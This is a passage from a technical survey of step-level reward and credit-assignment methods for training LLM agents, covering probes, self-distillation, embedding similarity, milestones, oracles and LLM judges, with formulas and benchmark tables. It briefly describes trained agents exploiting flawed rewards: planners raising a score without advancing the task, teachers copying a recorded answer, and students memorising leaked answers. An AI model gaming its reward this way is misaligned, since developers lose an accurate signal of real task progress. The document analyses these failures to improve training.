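Kim and colleagues built a test from attempts that already contained an error. In some cases the next step followed from the error, and in others it corrected the error and so contradicted the preceding text. Probes trained on activations did no better than chance, and tended to rate the steps that continued the error above the ones that corrected it. They conclude that the activations reflect whether a step fits the preceding text. An agent that consistently follows a false assumption therefore scores well, and training on this score would discourage it from correcting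 itself.

Attention patterns, which show which earlier tokens the model draws on, held up better on this test but were less accurate when there was no earlier error. PAIR combines the two:

fit score = σ(w₁ · activations + b₁)

final score = σ(w₂ · [attention features, fit score] + b₂)

Training sets the weights w and b, and σ again gives a probability. The fit score comes from a probe trained on error-free attempts. The second classifier is also trained on attempts with errors, so it can learn when to override the first. Both need labelled steps, but only once. When Kim and colleagues left one of the four error types out of training, accuracy on that type fell only slightly.

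They then trained Qwen2.5-7B agents with different step rewards on two sets of tool-use tasks. The table gives average success rates over three runs, in percent.

| Reward | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 18.5 | 38.8 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 13.7 | 38.4 |
| IGPO | 20.1 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 23.9 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 24.9 | 45.0 |

On GTA, the activation probe did worse than using no step reward, as the test on repaired errors would suggest, although success rates varied by about six points between runs. PAIR's lead over the judge on GTA is too small to be meaningful, but its lead over outcome rewards on ToolBench is clearer. Part of PAIR's success comes from rewarding a step for scoring above the running average of its attempt. Using the score directly gave 23.0% and 41.5%.

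## How does self-distillation give feedback on each step?

PAIR needs labelled steps to train its classifiers. Self-distillation instead uses material that training often produces anyway, such as an error message or another attempt that succeeded. The agent (the student) acts as usual. A copy of the same model (the teacher) then receives this material, called the privileged context, in its prompt and rescores what the student wrote. Researchers call the method on-policy because the teacher scores the student's own attempts instead of an expert's.

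### Rescoring the same words

Each token's score is the difference between two log-probabilities:

score = log π(token | history, privileged context) − log π(token | history)

Suppose a developer shows the teacher the environment's reply to the wasted action "go to shelf 3" in the vase attempt. The table uses invented probabilities and leaves out the word "to".

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
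|---|---|---|---|
| go | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| shelf | 0.60 | 0.72 | +0.18 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 |

The whole action scores −2.12, and the penalty comes entirely from the "3". GRPO would have given all three tokens the attempt's positive advantage. Training the student to match the teacher makes "3" less likely in this situation and makes the token the teacher rates as more likely, perhaps "4", more likely for the student too. The teacher generates no text and takes no actions, so rescoring takes much less compute than running new continuations. The agent won't have the privileged context when it is used, so training has to build the teacher's knowledge into its weights.

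### The link to value

If the privileged context were simply the fact that the attempt succeeded, and the teacher used this fact perfectly, the score would follow from Q and V. By Bayes' rule,

π(a | s, success) = P(success | s, a) × π(a | s) / P(success | s)

With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, P(success | s, a) is Q(s, a) and P(success | s) is V(s). Dividing both sides by π(a | s) gives

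π(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

Since Q = V + A, the ratio also equals 1 + A/V, as *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows. Its logarithm is therefore positive for actions better than the policy's average and negative for worse ones.

The table shows this for the page of search results used in the discussion of probability ratios. The Q-values are now the agent's own chance of success after each action, so V(s) is 0.61.

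| Action | Ordinary probability | Q | Probability given success | Log-ratio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 | +0.27 | +0.19 |
| Open the wrong item | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.49 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Go to the next page | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.11 |

The log-ratio gets the order and signs of the advantages right, but its scale depends on the state. *Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) gives the example of one step that raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 and another that raises it from 0.4 to 0.8. Both have a log-ratio of log 2, although their advantages are 0.1 and 0.4.

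A prompted model only approximates this ideal. The formula describes running the agent many times from one state, keeping the successful runs and counting how often each action appears in them. Adding a sentence about success to the prompt instead changes the model's predictions in whatever way it learned to respond to such sentences during training. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) states that a teacher's likelihood can stand in for an action value only under additional causal assumptions.

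The privileged context is also usually more specific than "success". If a developer gives the teacher a recording of an agent that went straight to shelf 6, the teacher will probably assign a low probability to shelf 5. But many successful attempts pass through shelf 5, so its probability given success could still be high. Conversely, *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) argues that a teacher given only a terse final answer cannot provide the ideal credit for each token, because the answer contains little information about the path to it.

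### HCAPO: success in the prompt

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) introduced the idea of comparing an action's probability given the outcome with its ordinary probability. The original approach requires a trained model of the first probability. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prompt the agent's own model instead. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt, rescores each action and multiplies the attempt's discounted return by a hindsight ratio:

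Q estimate = hindsight ratio × discounted return

HCAPO normalises these estimates within the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage. Failed attempts have a return of zero, so all their steps get the same estimate.

In theory, the ratio divides an action's hindsight probability by the same action's ordinary probability. HCAPO instead divides it by the average hindsight probability of all actions in the attempt. Suppose an attempt has two one-token actions. The first is routine, with a probability of 0.90 with or without hindsight. The second is decisive, and hindsight raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.60. The theoretical ratios are 1 and 3. With the paper's settings, which flatten the probabilities first, HCAPO's ratios are 1.04 and 0.96, so the routine action gets more credit. HCAPO therefore rewards actions that are likely in hindsight, whether or not hindsight changed their probability.

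The method still worked well in the experiments. With a 7B model, the success rate rose from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, about the same as GiGPO. On WebShop, the average attempt took about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Rescoring took 8.3% of training time. These results support using the method as a training reward, but they don't show that it estimates Q.

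Tan and colleagues found that the model gave low scores to preparatory actions on ALFWorld, such as walking to a sink before cleaning something. Averaging each step's estimate with the estimate for the next step raised the 7B agent's success rate to 96.9%. In successful attempts, they also set negative hindsight scores to zero, so a wasted step gets no bonus but still receives the attempt's positive advantage.

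### SDPO: training on the teacher alone

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (January 2026), Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which replaces GRPO's advantages with the teacher's scores. They tested it on single answers to coding and science questions and on single tool calls, not on long agent tasks.

The model writes a group of answers to a question. The teacher's prompt contains the question, a correct answer from the group if there is one, any error output from the failed attempt, and a request for a correct solution. The teacher then scores the original answer as if it were the reply to this prompt. In one example, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher disagrees mostly with the part of the code that sets the end of the range.

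SDPO minimises the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's predictions at every position:

loss = sum over positions of KL(student's next-token distribution ‖ teacher's next-token distribution)

In practice, self-distillation compares the student and teacher on the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position, so the student also learns about tokens it could have written instead. Training worked best when the teacher's weights changed slowly. A teacher that moved slowly away from the starting model reached a best accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher. A teacher that always used the student's latest weights reached 36.1% before training diverged.

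On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, an 8B model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. In a shorter comparison, accuracy was 39.9% when the teacher had only the error output, 42.6% when it had only a correct answer from the group, and 48.3% when it had both. A version that averaged all the token scores in an answer into one number still did better than GRPO, so part of SDPO's gain came from richer feedback rather than from scoring tokens individually.

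The method also depends on the model's ability to use feedback in its prompt. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

These coding results have a serious weakness because Hübotter and colleagues evaluated the model on the same problems they trained it on. They trained on all of the benchmark's problems with half of each problem's test cases, then evaluated with the full set. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 training steps.

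| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

With SDPO, the model learned the training problems but did not get better at programming in general. The original science tests used new questions, but from the same subject as the training questions. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained an 8B model on one science subject, SDPO lowered its average accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about 1.

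The paper also proves that distillation towards an ideal teacher pushes the model in the same direction as maximizing expected reward. In experiments on Qwen3 models, however, SDPO's updates matched the reward-maximizing direction for new problems less well than GRPO's did, and often pointed away from it. The teacher in the experiments was therefore far from the ideal one.

### Keeping the outcome reward

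Distillation alone can do more damage to agents. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentOPSD* that a 3B search agent's accuracy fell from 31.7% before training to 0.0% after distillation from a teacher with written skills, and a 7B agent's fell from 33.9% to 6.2%. Most methods for agents therefore keep GRPO and limit the teacher's influence.

One approach adds distillation as an auxiliary loss:

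total loss = GRPO loss + λ × distillation loss

SDAR, the method in *Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the teacher a written skill and weights each token by a gate, σ(β × score). *AHEAD* (2026) notes that the gate leaves the GRPO advantage unchanged. With β = 1, the gate is 0.55 for "shelf" in the earlier example and 0.09 for "3". In the pseudocode in *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026), the gate acts as a fixed weight, and the auxiliary loss raises the probability of every token the agent wrote in proportion to its gate. The loss therefore reinforces "shelf" six times as strongly as "3" but does not penalize "3", so any penalty has to come from GRPO. This protects the agent when the teacher wrongly gives a token a low score, but it also discards most of the information in low scores that are correct.

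*PCSD* (2026) also uses an auxiliary loss, but looks for support that persists over several neighbouring tokens. It combines their scores with weights that decay with distance, reduces the result where the teacher's support is declining, and passes it through a gate. This makes the signal less sensitive to isolated errors by the teacher. However, the important part of an agent's command may be an isolated token, like the "3". *PCSD* keeps its teacher frozen, so the training target doesn't shift, but the teacher cannot adapt as the agent improves.

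Another approach uses the teacher's scores to reweight the GRPO advantage. SERL, the method of Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, lets the outcome decide the direction of the update and the teacher adjust its size:

weight = exp(score) in a successful attempt, or exp(−score) in a failed one

SERL limits the weight to between 0.8 and 1.2 and, at the start of training, applies half of the resulting change to the advantage. If the attempt succeeded with a GRPO advantage of +1.73, the advantage for the "3" becomes +1.56. If it failed with an advantage of −0.58, the advantage for the "3" becomes −0.64. A tenfold fall in probability therefore changes the update by only 10%, and this effect fades over the first 50 training steps. Reasoning and formatting tokens keep their original advantage.

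Li and colleagues report that SERL outperforms GRPO by 14.7 points on ALFWorld and 16.0 on WebShop. SERL also includes a small distillation loss on the action tokens, so the gains can't be attributed to reweighting alone. They also compared several kinds of feedback and found that giving the teacher relevant information about an action worked better than simply giving it more context.

AgentOPSD reweights whole turns and takes the earlier ones into account. It adds up the token scores in a turn and treats the total as evidence about whether the attempt will succeed. The starting belief is the group's success rate, and each turn's evidence changes it in log-odds:

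log-odds after the turn = log-odds before the turn + turn score

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, so the belief starts at 0.25. A turn score of 0.69 doubles the odds and raises the belief to 0.40, a change of 0.15. The same score would raise a belief of 0.90 by only 0.05. AgentOPSD gives more weight to turns that move the belief furthest toward the actual outcome. The full method also makes older evidence count for less.

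These beliefs would be inaccurate even with a perfect teacher. If a turn raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.50, its ideal score is log(0.50/0.25) = 0.69, but the update raises the belief only to 0.40. This is because the correct change in log-odds compares an action's probability in successes with its probability in failures, while self-distillation compares its probability in successes with its overall probability. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the belief as a measure of relative support, not a calibrated probability.

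*StepOPSD* (Zhang, Lin and Wu, 2026) shows the teacher a successful attempt from the same group. It also gives every step the same total adjustment, so a long step doesn't count for more than a short one.

SERL's weights, like those of AgentOPSD and StepOPSD, cannot change the sign of the GRPO advantage, so training still reinforces a wasted step in a successful attempt. Like GRPO itself, they provide no training signal if all attempts in a group fail. An auxiliary loss can still train the agent on such a group, but that training then depends entirely on the teacher.

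### Learning from the next observation

The observation that follows an action gives the teacher feedback specific to that action, but it may reveal only a symptom of the mistake. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that invents a customer's name and postcode and uses them to look up the customer. The environment returns "user not found". A teacher that sees only this reply mainly penalizes the invented details, although the mistake was choosing that lookup tool in the first place.

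The method, called HINT (HERO in an earlier version of the paper), has the model reread the finished attempt and write a short diagnosis of each turn. The teacher for a turn receives this diagnosis, the next observation and the final outcome, but not the actions that followed. This lets the teacher use hindsight without having later actions to copy. The table shows the success rates of Qwen3-4B agents, in percent.

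| Training | Customer service (retail) | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 21.8 |
| Teacher with a successful demonstration | 22.5 | 17.4 |
| Teacher with the next observation | 30.4 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 65.0 |
| HINT | 34.9 | 68.8 |

HINT needs one attempt per task instead of GRPO's eight, and took about half as many GPU-hours on the retail tasks. It can also learn from a failed attempt without a successful one to compare it with. About a third of the diagnoses were wrong or empty, but HINT doesn't train the agent to write the diagnosis or to copy the corrected action that may come with it. Training directly on those corrections gave only 29.1% on the retail tasks and 46.7% on WebShop.

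Training with the demonstration made the agent perform worse than it did with no training. Liu and colleagues argue that the teacher rewarded actions for matching the demonstration, even if those actions did not make sense in the student's situation.

### When the teacher misleads

A teacher with privileged context can prefer an action for reasons the student cannot know. If the recording shows the vase on shelf 6, the teacher will favour "6" before the student has seen any shelf. Averaged over many random houses, such preferences would teach the student to search sensibly, but with a limited set of training tasks, the student can instead memorise which shelf goes with which task. *DemoPSD* (2026) attributes this leakage to an information gap that no student can close, and reports that SDPO's performance peaks early and then declines. Leakage can also appear in a student's words. *Learning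 from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) found that trained students referred to "the given solution" during a mathematics test in which they had only the questions.

A teacher's scores can also reflect style. Two correct derivations usually differ in wording and in the order of their steps, so a teacher given a reference solution may score almost every token of a different but correct answer poorly. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared this teacher with one given a critique of each step in the student's reasoning. On mathematics problems, training with the critiques gave accuracy 5.27 points higher than training with reference solutions and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. The token scores based on critiques were concentrated where the reasoning went wrong, while those based on reference solutions also pushed the model to change correct steps.

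Some stylistic changes remove useful behaviour. Teachers that already have the answer rarely express doubt, so students learn to write words like "wait" and to reconsider less often. Hübotter and colleagues present SDPO's much shorter answers as an efficiency gain, because GRPO's answers often went in circles. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* reports that accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% in relative terms for models trained to reason at length. Shorter answers are an improvement only if accuracy doesn't fall on new problems.

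Finally, the teacher may be wrong at some positions. *Privileged, but Biased* (Harne et al., 2026), cited by Adhinarta and colleagues, found that the teacher is strongly biased towards the solution in its prompt and can't consistently tell correct student answers from incorrect ones. Limits such as SERL's reduce the damage from bad scores but don't identify them.

### Choosing what to show the teacher

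*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 kinds of privileged context on three sets of agent tasks: ALFWorld, the retail part of tau2-bench, and AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated apps. Recordings of successful attempts generally worked better than summaries, skills or checklists. Adding the environment's observations to the recorded actions helped models without long reasoning, but lowered the reasoning model's performance on the retail tasks.

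This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that demonstrations harm agents, even though both teams used the same 4B model and similar retail tasks. The teams used different loss functions, and Zou and colleagues reported results from the best three consecutive checkpoints, which could hide a later decline. Liu and colleagues ran the demonstration experiment only once per model and benchmark. It is not yet clear whether full demonstrations are a good choice.

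The improvement in the teacher's own success rate was a poor guide for choosing a context on two of the three task sets. On ALFWorld, its correlation with the trained student's performance ranged from −0.56 to 0.46 across the contexts tested. The teacher could copy the last action of a recording without the steps that led to it, so its success rate measured how well it exploited the recording as much as what a student could learn.

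Zou and colleagues did better with a measure of whether the teacher objects to the right steps. A judge marks errors in failed attempts, and they calculate

error contrast = teacher's disagreement at marked errors − average disagreement at the same turn in attempts at the same task

A token counts as disagreement only if the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student does. Subtracting the average removes disagreement that would occur at that turn regardless of what the student did. The error contrast correlated positively with performance after training in all nine combinations of model and task set, but the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. The total size of the teacher's changes also correlated positively in eight combinations, but in the ninth, the reasoning model on the retail tasks, the correlation was −0.84. That model already solved 88.9% of those tasks at least once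 in four attempts, so large changes from the teacher had more room to lower its performance than to raise it.

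## Can closeness to the goal be measured directly?

A step score can also come from comparing the agent's current state with the finished task. An encoder is a model that turns text or an image into a vector, called an embedding, and similar inputs get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between a state vector s and a goal vector g is the cosine of the angle between them:

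similarity = (s · g) / (length of s × length of g)

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score for a step is the increase in similarity. Computing this score requires only an encoder and a goal, so a developer can do it even for a task that no agent has solved.

### A necessary detour

Suppose an agent is outside a locked study and the key is in the kitchen. The goal is a picture of the inside of the study, embedded as the vector (1, 0). The table uses invented chances of success and two-dimensional vectors, whereas real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

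| Action | State vector afterwards | Similarity | Change | Chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the locked door | (4, 3) | 0.80 | – | 0.40 | – |
| Go to the kitchen | (3, 4) | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Take the key | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.25 |
| Return to the door | (4, 3) | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Unlock the door and enter | (1, 0) | 1.00 | +0.20 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

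The kitchen looks less like the study than the door does, so going to the kitchen gets a negative score even though it makes success more likely. Taking the key is the most valuable step, but it scores zero because it barely changes the image.

The changes in similarity add up to +0.20 by any route, so a method that credits each step with all later changes, as in potential-based shaping, does not penalize the detour as a whole, but one that credits each step only with its own change does penalize the walk to the kitchen. Rewarding the similarity itself on every turn is worse, because waiting at the door for four turns earns 3.20, while the detour earns only 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 1.00 = 3.00 before the task ends.

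### CLIP as a reward for robots

The idea comes from robotics. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned images to place a picture close to its caption. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot using only CLIP's similarity between images of the robot and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward at every moment was the similarity itself, which suits these tasks because the robot has to take up a pose and hold it.

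The robot learned five of the eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged the attempts. Only the largest public CLIP model was good enough for the poses the robot learned.

An image vector also reflects things that have nothing to do with the task. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a description of the neutral state, "a humanoid robot", and moved each image vector part of the way towards the line through the two descriptions. With all the original vectors scaled to length 1, the reward is

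1 − ½ × (length of [α × projection of s onto the line + (1 − α) × s − g])²

At α = 0 this is the ordinary cosine, and at α = 1 only the position along the line counts. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

They also tested MountainCar, a standard problem that requires a detour. The car is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain speed. Training failed with the game's plain graphics but succeeded every time for most values of α after the researchers added realistic textures. With the textures and a high α, the reward roughly followed the shape of the terrain, so backing up the opposite slope probably earned some reward, unlike a detour required by a locked door.

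RoboCLIP, also from 2023, compares a video of the robot's whole attempt with a demonstration video or a description of the task. It gives the reward only at the end, so it replaces a hand-written test of success but does not score individual steps.

### Training distance to behave like value

CLIP's training teaches it which pictures match which captions, but not which situations tend to come shortly before others. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained an embedding on this order in time. Their method, VIP, uses a large collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. It treats the last frame of a clip as the goal and charges a cost of 1 for every frame before it. If d is the distance between a frame's vector and the goal's, consecutive frames should satisfy

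d(this frame) = 1 + γ × d(next frame)

The distance is then the discounted number of steps to the goal, which is the negative of the task's value function. With γ = 0.95, the five moments in the key example would have distances of 3.71, 2.85, 1.95, 1 and 0, so every step of the detour would bring the agent closer. Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM applies the same kind of consistency between neighbouring steps, but to a predicted number.

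Distances between images can't measure progress that isn't visible. For example, an agent at a door looks the same whether or not it has the key in its pocket, so any distance computed from the images will be the same in both cases.

VIP's reward is the drop in distance to the goal image at each step. Ma and colleagues show that, with discounting, this equals a potential-based bonus plus a small reward for being close to that image. The bonus doesn't change which policy is best, so the best policy under VIP's reward is the best one for staying close to the image, which may not be the best policy for the task.

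The VIP paper tested its reward on 12 kitchen tasks with a simulated robot arm, using a planner that tries many sequences of actions and keeps those with the highest reward. With VIP, the planner solved about 30% of the tasks, more than with CLIP or the other existing embeddings. When the planner could try more sequences, its success rate with VIP rose to about 44%, but it often fell with the strongest alternatives. A stronger planner is better at finding actions that raise a flawed score without advancing the task.

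A test on a real robot compared two ways of learning from about 20 demonstrations per task. One imitated every step equally, while the other gave more weight to steps with a high VIP reward. Both used VIP's embedding to process images, so the test separates the effect of the reward from the quality of the robot's vision.

| Task | Equal weights | Weighted by VIP reward |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% |
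| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% |
| Place a melon | 10% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten attempts, but the gains are large and appear on all four tasks. An embedding trained on the 20 demonstrations alone failed every time, so the method depends on a large and varied set of videos.

### Text and screens

There is less evidence on embedding similarity for language-model agents. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues test it as one of their signals, but other recent work uses embeddings for different purposes. *Beyond Timestamps* matches turns from different attempts if the agent's reasoning was similar enough, so that a self-distillation teacher can use context from the matching turns. *Right Makes Might* (2026) trains a model to have similar internal activations whenever it answers correctly. For agents that operate computers and phones, *SeekJudge* (2026) has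 a language model rate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 100.

Text observations have the same weakness as pictures. In ALFWorld, an embedding of the latest observation may not show whether the agent is carrying the vase. A developer could embed the whole history, but most of that text would be about places the agent has already left.

### Distance on a map

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a developer can measure distance there without relying on appearance. *AtlasVA* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that take images as input, using two maps of each environment. The danger map records where failed attempts ended, and the affinity map records where successful attempts went. Early in training, the maps mostly reflect hand-written rules, such as the shortest path to the target and corners where a box would get stuck. Data from the agents' own attempts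 gradually replaces these rules.

When the agent, or the object it is moving, goes from position p to p′, the reward is

λ₁ × [affinity(p′) − affinity(p)] − λ₂ × danger(p′)

Unlike the affinity term, the danger term is not a difference in potential. Wang and colleagues intend it to change the best policy so that the agent avoids risky shortcuts. It can also penalize the wrong places. For example, if an agent runs out of turns one square from the goal, that square becomes more dangerous on the map.

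An affinity map would also handle the key example poorly. Successful attempts pass through the kitchen, so the kitchen gains affinity, but the map has only one number per position and cannot show that the agent should leave once it has the key. For robot tasks with several stages, AtlasVA adds a separate bonus for completing a stage.

The paper calls the method teacher-free because no outside language model supplies feedback. But during training the simulator provides exact positions, the layout and the state of the objects, and a live website has no equivalent source of this information.

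With a 3B model, AtlasVA solved 79% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 61% for VAGEN, an earlier training method, and 70% for GPT-5. But the agent also sees the maps as images while it acts, and on new layouts the maps rely on freshly calculated paths to the target. Its lead over GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that the reward helped. Removing the reward but keeping the maps lowered performance on every benchmark, which is better evidence.

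### Milestones

Many tasks have recognizable stages, such as picking up an object before heating it. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses these stages to divide an attempt into segments. During ordinary GRPO training on ALFWorld, 39 to 47% of attempts completed at least one stage but failed the task, so they received the same zero reward as attempts that completed none.

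Their method, BEACON, rewards each action according to how soon a milestone follows:

reward = R × γ^(number of steps until the milestone)

Actions after the last milestone get zero. In the vase attempt, if the agent picks up the vase with its eighth action, R is 1 and γ is 0.95, then picking up the vase gets 1, going to shelf 6 gets 0.95, and the wasted "go to shelf 3" gets 0.77. BEACON then subtracts the average reward per step among attempts that reached the same milestone and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. If no other attempt reached it, the average is 0.84 and the wasted step gets −0.07. But the agent's first action gets −0.14, even if it was sensible, because the score depends only on how many steps before the milestone an action came. Comparing with other attempts mainly raises the scores of those that reached the milestone sooner.

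The table shows success rates for a 1.5B model, in percent.

| Method | ALFWorld, all tasks | ALFWorld, long tasks | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 53.5 | 21.1 | 56.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 79.5 | 25.8 | 65.0 |
| BEACON | 91.4 | 92.9 | 45.3 | 75.6 |

The 92.9% for long tasks appears to cover only one type of task, finding and placing two objects, because the long-task figures are identical to the figures for that type. Each evaluation used 128 attempts across all six types, so this type probably accounts for only a couple of dozen attempts. BEACON's gain over GiGPO is largest on ScienceWorld, where the environment signals when a subgoal is completed. BEACON uses these signals to assign credit and the other methods do not, so part of the gain may come from the extra information.

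The ablations support the use of real milestones. Dividing attempts at random points gave a 74.2% success rate on ALFWorld, hardly better than GRPO, while ignoring half of the real milestones still gave 82.8%. The whole-attempt advantage was also necessary. When Wang and colleagues removed it, success fell to 23.4%, because the agent learned to complete stages in ways that led to failure later.

One ablation also raises doubts about the precision of these numbers. With γ = 1, every action in a completed segment earns R, so the average is also R and the milestone term vanishes. BEACON should then match GRPO. It nearly did on ALFWorld, at 71.8%, but on WebShop it reached 64.1% against GRPO's 56.8%. Either the code differs from the published formula or results can vary by seven points between runs, and the experiments used only one random seed.

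BEACON detects milestones in ALFWorld and WebShop with hand-written rules that look for certain phrases in the environment's replies or for moves to a page closer to the right product. A task such as finding the cause of a software bug may have no visible event that marks partial success. BEACON also assumes that the route to a milestone hardly affects what follows, an assumption that fails if the agent has used up most of its turns.

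### Checking steps against a solver

A program that can solve the task from any point can also check each action. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such programs, called oracles. Its method, VPR, gives an action +1 if the oracle would choose it or rates it equally good. Most other legal actions score 0, and invalid ones score −1.

For Sokoban, the oracle searches for the shortest solutions and accepts every move that starts one. For Sudoku, it uses the known solution and prefers the cells with the fewest possible digits. A wrong digit also scores −1. For Minesweeper, it calculates the probability of a mine in each cell from what the player can see. If no move is certain, the least risky guess scores +1 even if it hits a mine. This avoids the problem of luck in the vase example.

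The scores are still not action values. In Sokoban, a harmless extra step and a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable can both score 0.

During training, the agent proposes four actions in each state, learns from their relative scores and takes one of the best. The oracle therefore also guides the agent towards states from which it can still succeed. The table shows the percentage of games a 4B model solved. VinePPO, a rollout-based method, estimates the value of each state from three continuations.

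| Method | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GRPO | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| VinePPO | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| VPR | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| Oracle playing alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.6 |

VPR's lead is large, but this was a difficult setting for rollouts. A model that solves 5.2% of Sokoban puzzles will fail all three continuations from the start about 85% of the time, and it almost never solves a Sudoku. This is the weak-prover problem that Setlur and colleagues described. A stronger model or more continuations might have done better, and Yuan and colleagues did not give the methods equal total computation. They also did not test direct imitation of the oracle, an obvious alternative when a perfect player is available.

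Errors in the oracle's scores hurt performance. Swapping the +1 and 0 scores for a random 20% of legal actions cut Sokoban success from 28.4% to 14.6%. Skills from the games transferred only weakly to other agent tasks. After training on mathematics and the three games, the model trained with VPR solved 16.1% of ALFWorld tasks and the one trained with GRPO solved 11.0%. Both models solved only about 1% of WebShop tasks.

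Customer service has no such solver, so for tau2-bench the researchers substituted a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It was given the user's hidden situation, the grading criteria and a reference solution, and it proposed three actions at each point. The agent scored +1 for matching any of them. On tasks held out from training, the VPR agent succeeded on 46.4% of airline requests and 55.3% of retail requests, compared with 34.8% and 43.4% for the agent trained with GRPO. In telecom, which neither agent had trained on, the VPR agent reached 22.5%, only slightly above the untrained model's 20.2%. The feedback drew on reference solutions that people had written for the benchmark, and a company training an agent on its own requests would have to write them itself.

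## How well can a language model grade steps when asked?

When no program can check an agent's steps, a developer can ask a language model to grade them. A prompted judge needs no training, reruns or access to the agent's probabilities. In tests by Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, simple prompts ranked actions better than more elaborate signals did. How close a grade comes to a value depends on what the developer shows the judge and what form of answer the prompt requests.

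### From a grade to a value

In the simplest prompt, we ask the model for a number. The table gives an invented example from the vase attempt, after the agent has found three empty shelves.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Put a vase in the safe. |
| History | The agent has looked at shelves 3, 4 and 5. All were empty. |
| Proposed action | go to shelf 6 |
| Request | From 0 to 100, how likely is the agent to finish the task if it does this next? Explain briefly, then give the number. |
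| Judge's output | Shelf 6 is unexplored and a vase could well be there, but it could also be in another part of the room. 70 |

If the judge gives "go to shelf 6" a 70 and "go to shelf 3" a 50, dividing by 100 gives Q estimates of 0.70 and 0.50. If the agent would choose shelf 6 with probability 0.8 and shelf 3 with probability 0.2, the estimate of V is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66. The advantages are then +0.04 for shelf 6 and −0.16 for shelf 3.

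These numbers are only as accurate as the judge's estimate of how often this agent succeeds. The prompt doesn't include how capable the agent is or how many turns remain, so the judge may grade the steps as if a better agent were taking them. Zhang recommends calibrating judges against real continuations. If the agent succeeds after only 40% of the steps graded around 70, a developer can count a 70 as 0.40. This takes far fewer reruns than labelling every step, but it can't fix grades that are in the wrong order, and the developer has to repeat it as the agent improves.

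*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) instead trains a value model that is given other attempts at the same task and their rewards. The average reward of these attempts indicates the value of the starting state, and the model can compare the current attempt with the successful ones.

### Rankings, averages and rubrics

Judges often give different pieces of work the same grade. Asking them to rank the candidate actions avoids ties, but a ranking has no zero point, so it suits selection better than training. The number of pairwise comparisons also grows quickly, from six for four candidates to 120 for 16.

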